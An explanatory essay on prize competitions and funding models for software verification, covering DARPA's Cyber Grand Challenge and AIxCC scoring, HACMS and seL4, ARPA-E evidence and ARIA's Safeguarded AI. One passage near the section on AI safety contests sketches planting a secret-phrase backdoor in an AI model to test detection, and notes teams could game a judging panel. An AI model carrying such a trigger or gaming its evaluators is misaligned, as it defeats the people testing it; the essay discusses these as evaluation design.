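Mike Walker, a DARPA program manager, launched the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2013, and more than 100 teams entered. In the 2015 qualifying event, their systems had 24 hours to analyze 131 unfamiliar programs. Seven systems reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. According to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the final lasted about nine hours and 96 rounds. The machines ran on a network with no outside connection, and their builders could not help them.

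DARPA supplied an operating system made for the contest, a stripped-down relative of Linux called DECREE. Programs could make only seven kinds of request to it, compared with several hundred on ordinary Linux. With so few ways to interact with their surroundings, they were easier to analyze than real software.

The machines received each program as compiled instructions, without its source code. Every program contained at least one planted flaw, and its author had to supply an input that triggered the flaw. The organizers called such an input a "proof of vulnerability", but it demonstrates the flaw on one example and is not a mathematical proof.

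Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain how they designed the scoring. A program that does nothing is perfectly secure, so they had to measure usefulness as well. Each author wrote a generator that produced thousands of tests, along with the rules for judging the answers. In each round, a machine's score for a program was

availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ran from 0 to 1, depending on how many tests the machine's version of the program passed, how fast it ran and how much memory it used. Security was 2 if no rival broke into that version during the round, and 1 otherwise. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the share of rivals that the machine broke into. A machine with an availability of 1 that resisted every attack and broke into three of its six rivals scored 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3.

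In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a machine could lose points by repairing a flaw. When it replaced a program, its availability for that round fell to zero, because downtime is expensive in the real world too. Suppose a machine has a perfect patch for a flaw, ten rounds remain, and it attacks nobody. With the patch, it scores nothing in the first round and 2 in each of the other nine, for a total of 18. If it leaves the flaw alone, it scores 10 if a rival exploits the flaw every round, but 20 if no rival finds it, two more than with the patch. David Brumley, whose team built the winning system, similarly writes in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018) that if a patch slowed a program by more than 5%, it could be better to keep running the faulty original.

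The scoring also had the unintended effect of encouraging choices that won points but had little to do with better defense. The organizers expected teams to use network filters against attacks, so they measured how much the filters slowed a program. Most teams then avoided filters, partly because they could not predict the penalty. One team designed its attacks to also slow its rivals' programs, since slower programs scored lower.

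### What Mayhem won and what became of it

Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won first place and $2 million. Xandra came second and won $1 million, and Mechanical Phish came third and won $750,000 (DARPA, 2016). Mayhem mainly combined two methods. Fuzzing runs a program on a huge number of varied inputs and watches for crashes. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and works out mathematically which values would reach a given part of the code. Fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution found 33%, but Brumley says symbolic execution often reached a promising place in the code first, and the fuzzer then continued from there.

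Walker said the event gave "clear proof of principle" that defense at machine speed was possible, according to DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). But the machines demonstrated flaws in only 20 of the 82 sets of programs used in the final, according to a message from Chris Eagle, one of the organizers, quoted in Stortz's *DARPA CGC Recap* (2017). Most of those flaws were of one simple and familiar type.

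Mayhem then played against the best human teams at DEF CON and finished last of 15, with 72,047 points to the winner's 113,555. The 14th-place team scored 73,368, and Brumley reports that Mayhem was ahead of some teams for two of the three days.

The technology moved into use slowly. ForAllSecure launched its first commercial product in 2019. The company later received a $45 million Pentagon contract, and SoS-VO's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs for the Pentagon* lists the Army, Navy, Air Force and the internet company Cloudflare among Mayhem's users. CRN's *Bugcrowd Acquires Mayhem Security To Boost Autonomous App Testing* reports that the company had 11 employees when the security firm Bugcrowd bought it for an undisclosed price. The contest led to a working product and a small business, though Brumley's group at Carnegie Mellon University had been doing the research for over a decade.

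DARPA also published the code the machines produced so that others could study it. But Stortz complained in 2017 that the agency had not released the operating system kernel used in the final or the code that measured the scores, which ruled out much of the analysis outsiders wanted to do.

### Real software in AIxCC

DARPA ran AIxCC with ARPA-H, a US agency that funds health research. ARPA-H put $20 million toward the prizes and the later use of the technology. This time the entrants worked on real open-source software written in C and Java, including the network tool Wireshark and libraries for reading documents and images. Forty-two teams competed in a semifinal in August 2024, and seven reached the final a year later, where their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help.

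For the final, each team received $85,000 in cloud computing and commercial AI model credits. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed analysis of the contest, puts the AI model credits at $50,000 per team, but DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) says that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every team $50,000 in credits.

The organizers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand. They modeled the flaws on old bugs but didn't copy them, because the originals might have been in an AI model's training data. A system could earn points in four ways.

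| Submission | Most it could earn | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Input that triggers a flaw | 2 | Shows that the flaw exists |
| Patch | 6 | Fixes it |
| Verdict on a warning from another tool | 1 | Separates real flaws from false alarms |
| Correctly linked report | 7 | Shows which of the items above concern the same flaw |

Scores also depended on speed. The first three kinds of submission lost value steadily until they were worth half at the deadline, usually 6 or 12 hours after the task opened. A patch submitted three hours into a 12-hour task earned 5.25 points instead of 6. A wrongly linked report lost points because it would waste a software maintainer's time.

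Inaccurate submissions also reduced a team's whole score for a task. If a share *r* of its submissions was accurate, the organizers multiplied the score by

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴.

At 90% accuracy the loss is negligible, at 50% it is about 6%, and at 40% it is 13%. The organizers chose this curve to let teams experiment while discouraging them from submitting many guesses.

In the AIxCC final, the organizers judged each patch by running the patched program on every relevant triggering input that any team had found, along with their own. This was an improvement on the semifinal, in which a team could submit a patch only for a flaw it had demonstrated itself. Three unscored practice rounds before the final let the organizers and teams find problems with their systems.

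### What the AIxCC figures count

At the award ceremony in August 2025, program manager Andrew Carney announced that the systems had found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43. The organizers later discovered that they had planted only 63, which raised the share of flaws found from 77% to 86% and the share patched from 61% to 68%.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 77% | 54 flaws found, out of the 70 first announced |
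| 86% | The same 54, out of the correct total of 63 |
| 61% | 43 flaws patched, out of 70 |
| 68% | The same 43, out of 63 |
| 80% | The same 43, out of the 54 that the systems found |

In the AIxCC final, teams patched 68% of all the planted vulnerabilities and 80% of those they identified. DARPA's results page mistakenly describes the 68% as a share "of the vulnerabilities identified". In the semifinal, the systems had found 37% of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 25%. This large increase doesn't reflect the teams' progress alone, because the two events used different software and different vulnerabilities, and AI models had improved in the meantime.

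The totals also combine the results of seven systems, so someone who ran only the winning system would have found fewer flaws. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won with 43 accurate demonstrations of flaws and 31 accurate patches.

DARPA reported that the systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues count 25 such flaws in ten projects and report that the systems patched 12 of them. Their later count probably includes flaws that the organizers had not yet confirmed when they announced the winners. The systems were useful beyond the contest because maintainers could now fix these flaws.

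DARPA's average cost of about $152 per competition task needs the most careful interpretation. Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, defines it more exactly as the cost per success, counting any accepted demonstration, patch, verdict or linked report as a success. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models. Dividing this by $152 gives about 2,360 successes, far more than the number of flaws, so the figure must include many repeated demonstrations of the same flaw. One system, Lacrosse, produced over 1,200 demonstrations of a single flaw before it crashed.

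A maintainer would care more about the cost of a distinct, correct fix. Team Atlanta spent about $103,000 and produced 31 accurate patches, or roughly $3,300 per patch. That is about 20 times the advertised figure, though still cheap compared with what companies often pay human experts. Neither figure includes the two years of work spent building the systems.

### What decided the scores

Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than the security company Trail of Bits, which came second with 219.4. Theori, a US and South Korean company, came third with 210.7. The prizes were $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliability and accuracy mattered most. The organizers released tasks in seven phases. Trail of Bits's system stopped working after the third phase and Theori's after the fourth, and Team Atlanta built most of its lead while those systems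 were down. Another team came second at demonstrating flaws but earned little for patches because of a bug in its submission software.

Before penalties, Theori was ahead of Trail of Bits by about seven points. Only 44% of Theori's submissions were accurate, and the resulting penalty of 16.3 points dropped it to third place.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how hard the tasks were. Given the right part of each program to test, an ordinary fuzzer triggered 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Given a triggering input for each flaw, Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent running a model from early 2025, correctly patched 33. They estimate that a system that applied such basic methods reliably would have finished in the top three. The finalists still did something new, since they triggered 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, mostly with the help of language models. (Several of the paper's contributors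 took part in the contest as organizers or competitors, including a leader of Team Atlanta, so their praise of the winner's design deserves some caution.)

Their most important finding for verification is that Claude Code's patches passed every automatic check, including the programs' tests, for 53 flaws, but human reviewers judged them wrong for 20 of these. Some patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, for example by limiting how often a loop could run. One patch made an image library produce the wrong colors along edges. Another stopped archive-unpacking software from writing files outside the chosen folder but also altered the links between files.

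The finalists' patches went through the same kind of automatic checks, so some of the 43 flaws DARPA counts as patched may have been repaired incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future contests judge whether a patch preserves what the program is meant to do. They also want organizers to enter a simple system for comparison, record enough data to explain each failure, and add a track with small budgets, since few maintainers could spend hundreds of dollars on a single task.

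### Prizes for using the technology

DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important software outside the contest. Each team could earn up to $200,000, with a limit of $10,000 per project. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, by the end of this phase in March 2026. They had earned $830,000 by then.

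The teams had to adapt their systems to real projects, which do not come with neatly prepared tasks and whose maintainers need readable reports. Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slow to adopt the tools. A Theori researcher said that his company had agreements with fewer than five of them, and that some were interested but could not get permission. The final tested whether the systems could find and fix flaws, but not whether organizations such as hospitals and water companies would allow their use.

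### When a prize competition works

Both contests were possible because machines could check the answers. Anyone can confirm that an input crashes a program by running the program on it. The organizers therefore did not have to trust the teams or understand their methods, and a two-person team from the University of Idaho could reach the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge final on the same terms as a large defense contractor.

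The AIxCC organizers could measure what the systems missed among the flaws they had planted, because they knew the total. The systems found 86% of them. The systems also found 25 real flaws, but nobody knows how many real flaws the code contained, so those 25 could be most of them or a tiny share.

Scoring was fast and took few resources, so teams had many chances to improve. Team Atlanta's win depended on software that kept running for six days, and teams learn to build such software by watching earlier versions fail.

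Prizes also suit a field that already has most of the methods it needs. Fuzzing and symbolic execution existed before 2013, and language models that could write code existed before the AIxCC final. The contests rewarded combining these methods into working systems. HACMS instead paid its teams' salaries while they developed new programming languages, work that few companies would have taken on for a chance at a prize.

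The contests reward finding faults, whereas assurance research tries to prove that a whole class of faults is absent. An entrant who found every planted flaw would have shown skill at searching, but the program could still be unsafe because of flaws nobody planted. The 2016 machines demonstrated flaws in 20 program sets written for the contest, and in at least five of these they found flaws that the programmers had not intended.

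Organizers could use a proof checker to score entries without knowing which flaws exist. But an entrant may have proved something trivial, so the contest also has to test the specification.

### A sketch of a contest for proofs

Existing contests cover parts of this. SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verifiers, uses programs whose correct verdicts are mostly known, and it penalizes a tool more for wrongly calling a program correct than for a false alarm. But the organizers choose the properties to check, so SV-COMP does not test whether anyone can write a good specification. The annual contest for neural network verifiers has the same limit. At VerifyThis, also annual, participants write both the specifications and the proofs for informally stated problems, but human judges have to assess the results.

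A prize competition could combine these features with the scoring from DARPA's contests. The task might be to write software that unpacks archives, restoring every file correctly and never writing outside the chosen folder. Teams would get a plain-language description, a set of tests and several weeks, since proofs take longer to write than patches. Each team would submit a program, a formal specification and a proof that the program meets it. A proof checker would reject invalid proofs, and the tests would measure whether the program was correct and fast enough to use.

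The organizers would also secretly write, say, 20 faulty unpacking programs, each with an input that makes it fail. A good specification should rule out all of them. One that only forbids writing outside the folder might rule out five, because even a program that restores no files satisfies it. A fuller specification might rule out 18.

Next, the teams would attack one another's specifications, as the machines attacked one another's programs in 2016. To show that a specification is too weak, a rival would submit three things:

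- a faulty program
- a proof that this program meets the specification
- an input on which the program fails one of the organizers' tests

A computer can check all three. Rivals could therefore expose weaknesses that the organizers had not thought of. The score might be

availability × share of faulty programs ruled out × 2 if no rival succeeds, or 1 if one does.

With equally usable programs, the team with the fuller specification would score 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if its program resisted every attack. The team with the weak specification would score 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 once a rival had broken its program.

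In a final round, the organizers would change the requirements, for example by adding a new archive format, and give the teams a few days to update the program and proof. This would test how much work maintenance takes. Unlike in PROVERS, the teams would not propose the changes themselves.

This design still depends on the organizers' tests. If no test covers links between files, a specification that allows a program to alter them could win. Reviewers would therefore need to read at least the leading specifications. Zhang and colleagues' two reviewers spent two person-weeks on patches for 63 flaws, so such a review is feasible for a final with a few teams. The teams would also have to list everything they left unproved, such as the behavior of the disk. Human attackers would be better than a formula at judging whether those assumptions hold.

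### What a contest for AI safety would lack

Everyone can agree on what it means to unpack an archive correctly, but a contest for AI safety guarantees would mostly lack an equally clear test for whether an output or action is harmful. The organizers could appoint a panel to judge a chatbot's advice, but then teams would compete to satisfy the panel. The Cyber Grand Challenge suggests that they would find ways to do so that the organizers had not expected.

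Organizers could instead plant a fault in an AI model by training it to misbehave when a secret phrase appears, then score how often teams detect it. Although this would help compare detection methods, it would not show whether a safety guarantee is correct. A team might offer a proof that a model without the secret phrase is safe, but the organizers could not confirm this, because ordinary training may have produced other faults they don't know about. A planted fault may also be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident.

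A simulated world comes closer to having a known answer. The organizers could write a simulator of an electricity grid, keep some of its rules secret, and give teams measurements from it. Each team would build a world model and a controller, and prove an upper limit on the chance of a blackout. If a team claimed the chance was below 1 in 10,000 per day, the organizers could simulate 30,000 independent days. If they saw no blackouts, they could be 95% confident that the claim was true. If the real chance were 1 in 1,000, they would expect about 30 blackouts, and the claim would fail.

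Such a contest would test the step that HACMS mostly avoided, building a model of the surroundings from incomplete evidence. However, the organizers would know the right answer only because they had written the simulated world themselves. Their simulator would include the failures they had thought of, and perhaps some that emerged from its rules, but not kinds of storm or human error that they had left out. Checking the same claim on a real grid would take more than 80 years of operation without a blackout, with the grid, its users and the controller all staying the same.

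## Do fixed terms and powerful program managers suit verification research?

Unlike the prize competitions, HACMS gave a program manager the power to direct the work, and its admirers credit much of its success to that arrangement. Few studies have tested whether they are right. The history of seL4 and CompCert suggests that such programs are good at applying existing proofs to working machines, but less good at producing or sustaining the underlying research.

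### The argument for a manager with a deadline

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes an ideal in which one manager runs a program from design to handover. A manager who controls the money can bring together people who would otherwise have little reason to meet. The HACMS ground team, led by HRL, combined the Australian group behind seL4, five American universities, the software firm Galois and the US Army's vehicle research center. A professor with an ordinary grant could hardly have recruited an army laboratory or paid for its truck.

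The manager can also move money away from failing work. Former DARPA director Arati Prabhakar thinks this is a large part of why the model works, according to IFP's *Fund Organizations, Not Projects* (2022). The person who designs the research also controls its budget, as a manager in a private company often would.

Finally, a team with an end date has to demonstrate results by then. By the end of HACMS, seL4 ran on two aircraft and two ground vehicles. *Starting 2017 off strong* (2017), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes how the seL4 group, then part of CSIRO, had to make its tools work with its American partners' tools, and how its proof engineers delivered "under tight time constraints".

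HACMS did not fully match the ideal. It had three program managers in under five years, and its deadline applied more to the vehicles than to the proofs. When the program ended, part of seL4's proof for 64-bit x86 processors was still unfinished.

### What the studies found

Adam Russell, who spent 11 years at such agencies and helped set up ARPA-H, writes in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying* (2023) that there is too little data to know what makes them succeed, although there are "plenty of opinions".

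The best-known study of DARPA's managers is by Erica Fuchs of Carnegie Mellon University. *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* examines the agency's Microsystems Technology Office, which funds research on computer chips. Slides published by ITIF, a Washington think tank, list 50 semi-structured interviews with program managers, professors and people at companies such as Intel, IBM and several start-ups. Fuchs found that the managers stayed in constant contact with researchers, connected groups that did not know each other and set competing technologies against one another. She contrasts this approach with both leaving technology to markets and having governments pick winners.

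HACMS seems to fit this description closely. But the interviews covered one office, in an industry where companies were eager for the results, and they could not show what would have happened without the managers.

In a 2019 analysis, Fuchs, Pierre Azoulay, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney argue that the "ARPA model" suits research with a practical mission, in a young technology, where good ideas are failing to reach the people who could use them. Software verification in 2012 fits that description well, since researchers had proved a kernel correct but almost no manufacturer was using a verified kernel. The analysis explains when the model should work but offers little evidence that it does. In her slides, *ARPA* (2019), Fuchs calls large-scale causal evaluation "elusive".

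The best data on program managers' discretion come from ARPA-E, which Congress created to do for energy what DARPA does for defense. ARPA-E asks outside experts to score every full proposal but lets its program directors ignore the scores. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) compares the directors' choices with what the reviewers would have chosen for 1,216 proposals submitted between 2009 and 2015. An extra point on the five-point scale raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 if the agency had simply funded the highest-scoring proposals. Directors favored proposals that at least one reviewer scored very highly, and a low score from another reviewer did not deter them.

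Of 165 completed projects, 55% would have missed the cut if ARPA-E had ranked proposals by average score. These projects did about as well as the others on publications, patents and early business results. This is reassuring, but the sample is small. About 32% of all the projects had some business result, such as private investment or a new product. With 91 projects in one group and 74 in the other, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 14 percentage points, so a substantial advantage for either group could have gone unnoticed. Nor does anyone know what the high-scoring proposals that the directors turned down would have achieved. (Kearney also invests with a firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded.)

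Managers seem to use their power to stop work sparingly. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) examined 440 completed projects and found that the agency had ended 25 (about 6%) early. On average, directors added $0.2 million to a project's budget and half a year to its schedule. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and 70% had a change of program director.

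Each quarter the directors rated projects green, yellow or red. A red project had a 66% chance of being red again the next quarter. If those odds stayed the same, the average red spell would last about nine months. ARPA-E had no rule that ended a project after two red quarters, and some projects recovered after several. But a rating can also improve because the director has changed the project's milestones, and the National Academies could not tell these cases from real recoveries.

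In an earlier paper, *Know when to fold ’em* (2020), Goldstein and Kearney found that directors responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose time or money the directors cut produced fewer short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size. Either the directors had correctly identified weak projects or the cuts themselves reduced the results.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a 2020 *Nature Energy* study in which Goldstein and other researchers followed 25 startups that ARPA-E had funded in 2010. The startups patented more than both rejected applicants and similar clean-energy companies. They had more business success than the rejected applicants, but about the same as the similar companies. ARPA-E objected that the study left out startups that had grown from university research the agency sponsored, according to Physics Today's *ARPA-E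 can't reach the promised land alone*.

Governments have copied the model without waiting for better evidence. When the Dutch government was considering an agency of its own, it received Renaissance Philanthropy's *Internationale benchmark van gecoördineerde onderzoeksprogramma's* (2026), which compares six existing agencies. All six, including DARPA and ARIA, follow the ARPA model, so the comparison can help a government run such an agency but can't show whether another kind of funder would have done better.

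None of this research covers verification, where it is unusually hard to tell a failing project from a difficult one. A manager who visited the xv6 researchers during the second of their three attempts at a hard problem would have seen them throwing work away. But some proofs have checkpoints. The seL4 team spent about eight person-years proving that its detailed model followed the more abstract one, then less than three proving that the C code followed the detailed model. A reviewer could have examined a finished theorem after the first proof.

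### Who paid for seL4 and CompCert?

DARPA's managers knew that they were building on other people's work. Fisher and colleagues present seL4 and CompCert as evidence that verification had become practical, and give several reasons. Proof tools had become good enough for people other than their inventors to use, and both computers and algorithms were faster. On the same 2011 machine, the best 2002 program for solving large logic formulas took about 1,000 seconds on a set of 80 problems, and the best 2011 program took 40. Academics had driven that improvement through an annual competition.

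Australian taxpayers funded seL4. The kernel's designers and verifiers worked at NICTA, a national information technology research center that the Australian government founded in 2002 and supported together with several states. They finished the main proof in 2009. They used the proof assistant Isabelle, which Lawrence Paulson started at Cambridge in 1986 and which researchers there and in Munich had been improving ever since.

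France paid for most of CompCert. Xavier Leroy worked at Inria, the national computer science institute, which gives many researchers permanent posts. France's national research agency also supported the project. CompCert's proof assistant, Coq (now called Rocq), grew out of work that began at Inria in 1984.

By the time DARPA started HACMS, public funders in at least four countries had been paying for the foundations for more than 25 years. Nobody in 1986 could have planned to produce a verified helicopter in four years. But when HACMS began, seL4 had been finished for three years and no aircraft was using it. HACMS paid for the missing pieces, such as device drivers and support for running Linux as a guest. Trustworthy Systems also lists some new theory among its HACMS work, including the proof that seL4 can keep one program's information from reaching another.

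### What happened to the seL4 group

Long-term public funding was less secure than it looked. In 2014, midway through HACMS, the Australian government announced it would stop funding NICTA. The center merged into CSIRO, which in 2017 celebrated the HACMS results and said it was committed to making verification cheaper. In 2021 CSIRO ended its support for the verification group, saying the technology was mature enough for others to look after.

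Some of the team stayed together as a smaller research group at the University of New South Wales under Gernot Heiser. Gerwin Klein, June Andronick and Rafal Kolanski, who had led much of the proof work, founded the company Proofcraft. The seL4 Foundation, which the team had helped set up under the Linux Foundation in 2020, looks after the kernel and its proofs with money from member organizations. In December 2023, two years after the Australian institution that had supplied the HACMS kernel left the work, DARPA named HACMS its most impactful program of ten years earlier.

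The kernel survived because it had paying users and the team had released it as open source in 2014. Relying on customers is a fragile way to maintain a proof. Every new processor and feature needs more proof, and customers will pay for the work they need but are much less willing to pay for tidying a library that everybody uses. DARPA has returned as a customer through its PROVERS program.

CompCert has had an easier time. Its principal author kept a permanent research position, and the German company AbsInt sells licenses to industrial users. DARPA relied on publication for AIxCC. Finalists had to release their systems as open source to collect their prize money, according to DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025). Trail of Bits also released a version of its system that runs on a laptop. Publishing software lets others maintain it but does not fund that work.

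AI agents may make proofs easier to maintain, if they can repair other proofs as quickly as they repaired those for xv6. A funder that cannot promise twenty years of salaries might be able to pay for agents to do the repairs. Someone would still have to notice when an update changes what needs to be proved.

### The case for longer money

IFP wants the US government to fund independent research organizations as well as projects, so that researchers can decide how to spend the money. According to Good Science Project's *It's a DARPA-filled Week*, John Paschkewitz and Dan Patt, both former DARPA program managers, argue against creating an ARPA for every problem. They don't think goal-oriented research can fix everything that is wrong with American innovation.

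The economist Gustavo Manso has given the argument a theoretical basis, which the National Academies summarize. Short contracts and strict rules for ending them work well for people improving a known technology, but people looking for a new one need time and tolerance for failure. Azoulay, Manso and Joshua Graff Zivin tested this in 2011 by comparing biologists the Howard Hughes Medical Institute funded on long, forgiving terms with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary federal grants. The institute's scientists produced influential papers at a much higher rate, but also had more failures. Some of the difference may come from the institute's careful selection of scientists, and biology is very different from proof engineering.

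The argument is strongest for proof libraries. A library grows by thousands of small additions, has no natural final test, and is most useful to people who haven't started their projects yet. Almost half the labor behind the first seL4 proof went into reusable tools and libraries. A manager with a flight demonstration due in eighteen months would have good reason to cut that work.

Long-term funding has its own weaknesses. Before DARPA's HACMS program, nobody required the seL4 team to put its kernel in a helicopter or hired attackers to spend six weeks trying to get past it. Long-term funding and HACMS served different purposes, and HACMS would probably have failed if it had tried to serve both in four and a half years. Even the National Academies' evaluation of ARPA-E, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (2026), calls for reliable funding for the agency as a whole.

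### Newer ways to pay

Some newer funders try to combine a deadline with a stable team. A focused research organization (FRO) is a temporary nonprofit whose full-time staff build one tool or dataset that neither a university laboratory nor a company would. It usually gets tens of millions of dollars over about five years. The Lean FRO, which develops the Lean proof assistant, started in 2023 with a five-year plan, mostly philanthropic money and the goal of supporting itself afterward. This model suits a proof assistant, because thousands of users need someone to fix bugs and few people would build an academic career on fixing them. But the plan ends in 2028, and a proof assistant needs maintenance for as long as anyone relies on its proofs.

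Philanthropists also use ordinary grants. Renaissance Philanthropy runs the AI for Math Fund, backed by the trading firm XTX Markets. In 2025 it awarded $18 million to 29 projects, many of them on proof assistants and AI systems that write proofs. The average grant was about $620,000, enough for a few people for a year or two. The same year, the UK's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project with £15 million from government, companies and charities, for research on keeping AI systems under control. Grants like these suit theory and let a funder back many ideas at once, but nobody is responsible for combining the results into one working system.

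In June 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a coauthor of the guaranteed-safe AI proposal, launched LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory with about $30 million to build AI systems that are safe by design. A permanent laboratory can change its plans without renegotiating a contract with every team, but it has no outside manager to tell it that an approach has failed.

### Does a four-year plan fit a field that changes in months?

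HACMS could plan for four and a half years because its problem changed little. The engineers replaced the quadcopter's processor, but the helicopter was the same kind of machine in 2017 as in 2012, and C programs had the same kinds of bugs. Proof tools improved steadily and predictably.

A program on AI doesn't have that stability. FAS estimates that managers spend six to twelve months designing a program before they ask for bids, so some of a plan's assumptions are already a year or two old when work starts. DARPA designed the 42-month PROVERS program in 2023 around a shortage of people who could write and repair proofs. By 2026, AI agents were doing most of that work on xv6. The program's goal is still sensible, but a team that followed its original plan exactly would be solving a partly outdated problem.

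AIxCC handled the same difficulty better. Fisher, who then directed the DARPA office that ran it, recalls that the competitors at first expected traditional program analysis to win, but learned over two years how much language models could add. DARPA did not have to rewrite its plan when they changed their minds, because it had specified how it would judge the results and left the methods open. Teams could switch to a better AI model as soon as one appeared.

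A fixed term works if the program's test will still matter at the end. Finding and fixing flaws in C code was as useful in 2025 as in 2023. A test for an AI safety guarantee becomes outdated sooner, since a program planned around chatbots in 2023 would have delivered its results when AI agents could run programs and contact outside systems. Specifications for conventional software stay relevant much longer, so a kernel that isolates whatever runs on it is a safer subject for a long program than a proof about any particular neural network.

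Managers can also plan over shorter periods. ARIA dropped the machine-learning strand of Safeguarded AI partway through and now sets its security teams a new target every eight weeks. If the first teams run for the full 15 months, their funding will end around December 2027, and anyone who has adopted their software by then will need someone to keep its proofs up to date.

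## Who will use the result, and which domain should be demonstrated first?

People keep a proof up to date only while somebody uses the software it covers. Program managers therefore look for a transition customer, an organization that intends to use a program's result and helps shape it for that use. HACMS had Boeing and the US Army on its teams, while the first teams that ARIA funded to apply Safeguarded AI had to find their own users. Software that confines AI systems in data centers looks like the best domain now open to a safety program for a first demonstration, but it would not test the world model, the part of guaranteed-safe AI that critics doubt most.

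### An open vehicle and a restricted one

HACMS gave each team two vehicles. Every researcher in the program could examine and modify the first, which Fisher and colleagues call the experimental vehicle. The second, the transition vehicle, was proprietary or otherwise restricted, and only researchers with ties to the organization behind it had access. Researchers developed their tools on the experimental vehicle, and experts who knew the transition vehicle then applied the tools to it. The air team paired its hobbyist quadcopter with Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. The ground team paired a small US Army robot called GVR-BOT with the Heavy Equipment Transporter, an army truck, according to CSIRO.

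The quadcopter let the researchers start over. It came with a single block of software, no real-time operating system and no security. Within six months they had replaced its processor and reorganized its code so that the rest of the autopilot could run on either processor. They also published all their code so that outsiders can check it, which would have been difficult with Boeing's aircraft.

The mission computer added in phase 2 made the drone more complicated than a quadcopter needs to be. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the team wanted the drone's layout to match the helicopter's. This let researchers who could not work on the helicopter work on its design problems.

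The helicopter imposed constraints that a research group would probably not have chosen, such as a large body of old code and a flight computer tied to a commercial operating system. Flying it also tested whether verified code was fast enough for a real aircraft. The flight took place 18 months earlier than planned, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling when the helicopter ran the HACMS software.

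Boeing's own engineers did most of the rework, which helped because they knew the aircraft. Splitting its software into isolated parts meant weighing stronger isolation against slower communication and more rewriting, which is hard to do without knowing what each part does. Their work also showed that people who were not verification specialists could use the results. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts worldwide, so a method that needed several of them for every vehicle would not have spread far. Having Boeing's engineers do the work also kept the skills at a company that builds aircraft.

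However, Boeing was paid to be on the team and could ask the tools' inventors for help, so its participation is weaker evidence of demand than buying the tools with its own money would have been.

In phase 3 the researchers looked for more users through studies with military programs. These covered small ground robots, kits that make transport vehicles drive themselves, control screens for shipboard machinery, networked weapons and satellites. Each study produced a report on which HACMS technologies could help, and some teams also tried them on part of the system. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would begin to require proofs in their contracts. Companies would then have to learn the methods and could reuse them in civilian products such as insulin pumps.

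### ARIA's search for customers

ARIA invited applications for Safeguarded AI in August 2024. It set aside £5.4 million for about ten teams to run projects of 12 to 15 months, and planned to give a little over £8 million more to the best two to four. ARIA wanted to show that AI with safety guarantees could bring economic benefits that ordinary AI could not. It hoped that at least one operator would be using a safeguarded system in its daily work by 2028.

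The agency wanted domains in which computers manage physical processes. Its examples included balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid, adjusting clinical trials while they run, assigning radio channels in a telecommunications network, and managing supply chains. A suitable domain had to meet seven conditions:

- Its problems come in a range of sizes, from simple to complex.
- Scientists already understand it, so that the difficulty lies in the number of moving parts.
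- Small errors in the starting data do not make prediction hopeless.
- Unreliable AI is a serious barrier to automation there.
- The data are free of systematic bias, or the team has a plan to deal with it.
- Full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.
- Operators already have some method, however costly or approximate, to compare with the new one.

ARIA excluded verified software because the agency thought AI researchers already accepted the approach as possible and valuable there, though it considered the area highly suitable for a simpler version of the gatekeeper. ARIA also offered to fund customers alongside developers, which brought the plan closer to HACMS. Teams were to produce test problems, data or simulators, ways of evaluating a controller, and a credible path to deployment, but did not have to deliver a working safeguarded system in this phase.

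### The pharmaceutical supply chain project

One of the teams came from HASH, a British-led startup that makes software for combining data and supporting decisions. According to HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, the team held more than a hundred interviews in 2025 with over 80 supply chain professionals at more than 40 biopharmaceutical companies. It built a library of supply chain processes and turned them into mathematical models with the University of Oxford and other researchers in the program. It also generated artificial supply chain data and described six possible uses, with the data and safety rules each would need.

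One use is keeping medicines cold in transit. Many must stay between 2 and 8 °C. Today staff often learn of a temperature breach only after a sensor has recorded it, and then have to decide whether the product is still usable. HASH proposes a system that would predict a breach and act before it happens, for example by rerouting the shipment or pausing it somewhere cool.

Suppose a shipment is at 6.5 °C and the world model predicts that it will warm by between 0.1 and 0.3 °C an hour. In the worst case it reaches the limit after

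(8 − 6.5) ÷ 0.3 = 5 hours.

If the journey has seven hours left, the system cannot prove that the shipment will arrive below 8 °C, because it might reach 8.6 °C. It can prove that diverting to a cold store three hours away is safe, because the shipment would arrive at 7.4 °C or less. As with the braking vehicle, the proof depends on the model, and the shipment may warm much faster than 0.3 °C an hour if the cooling unit fails completely.

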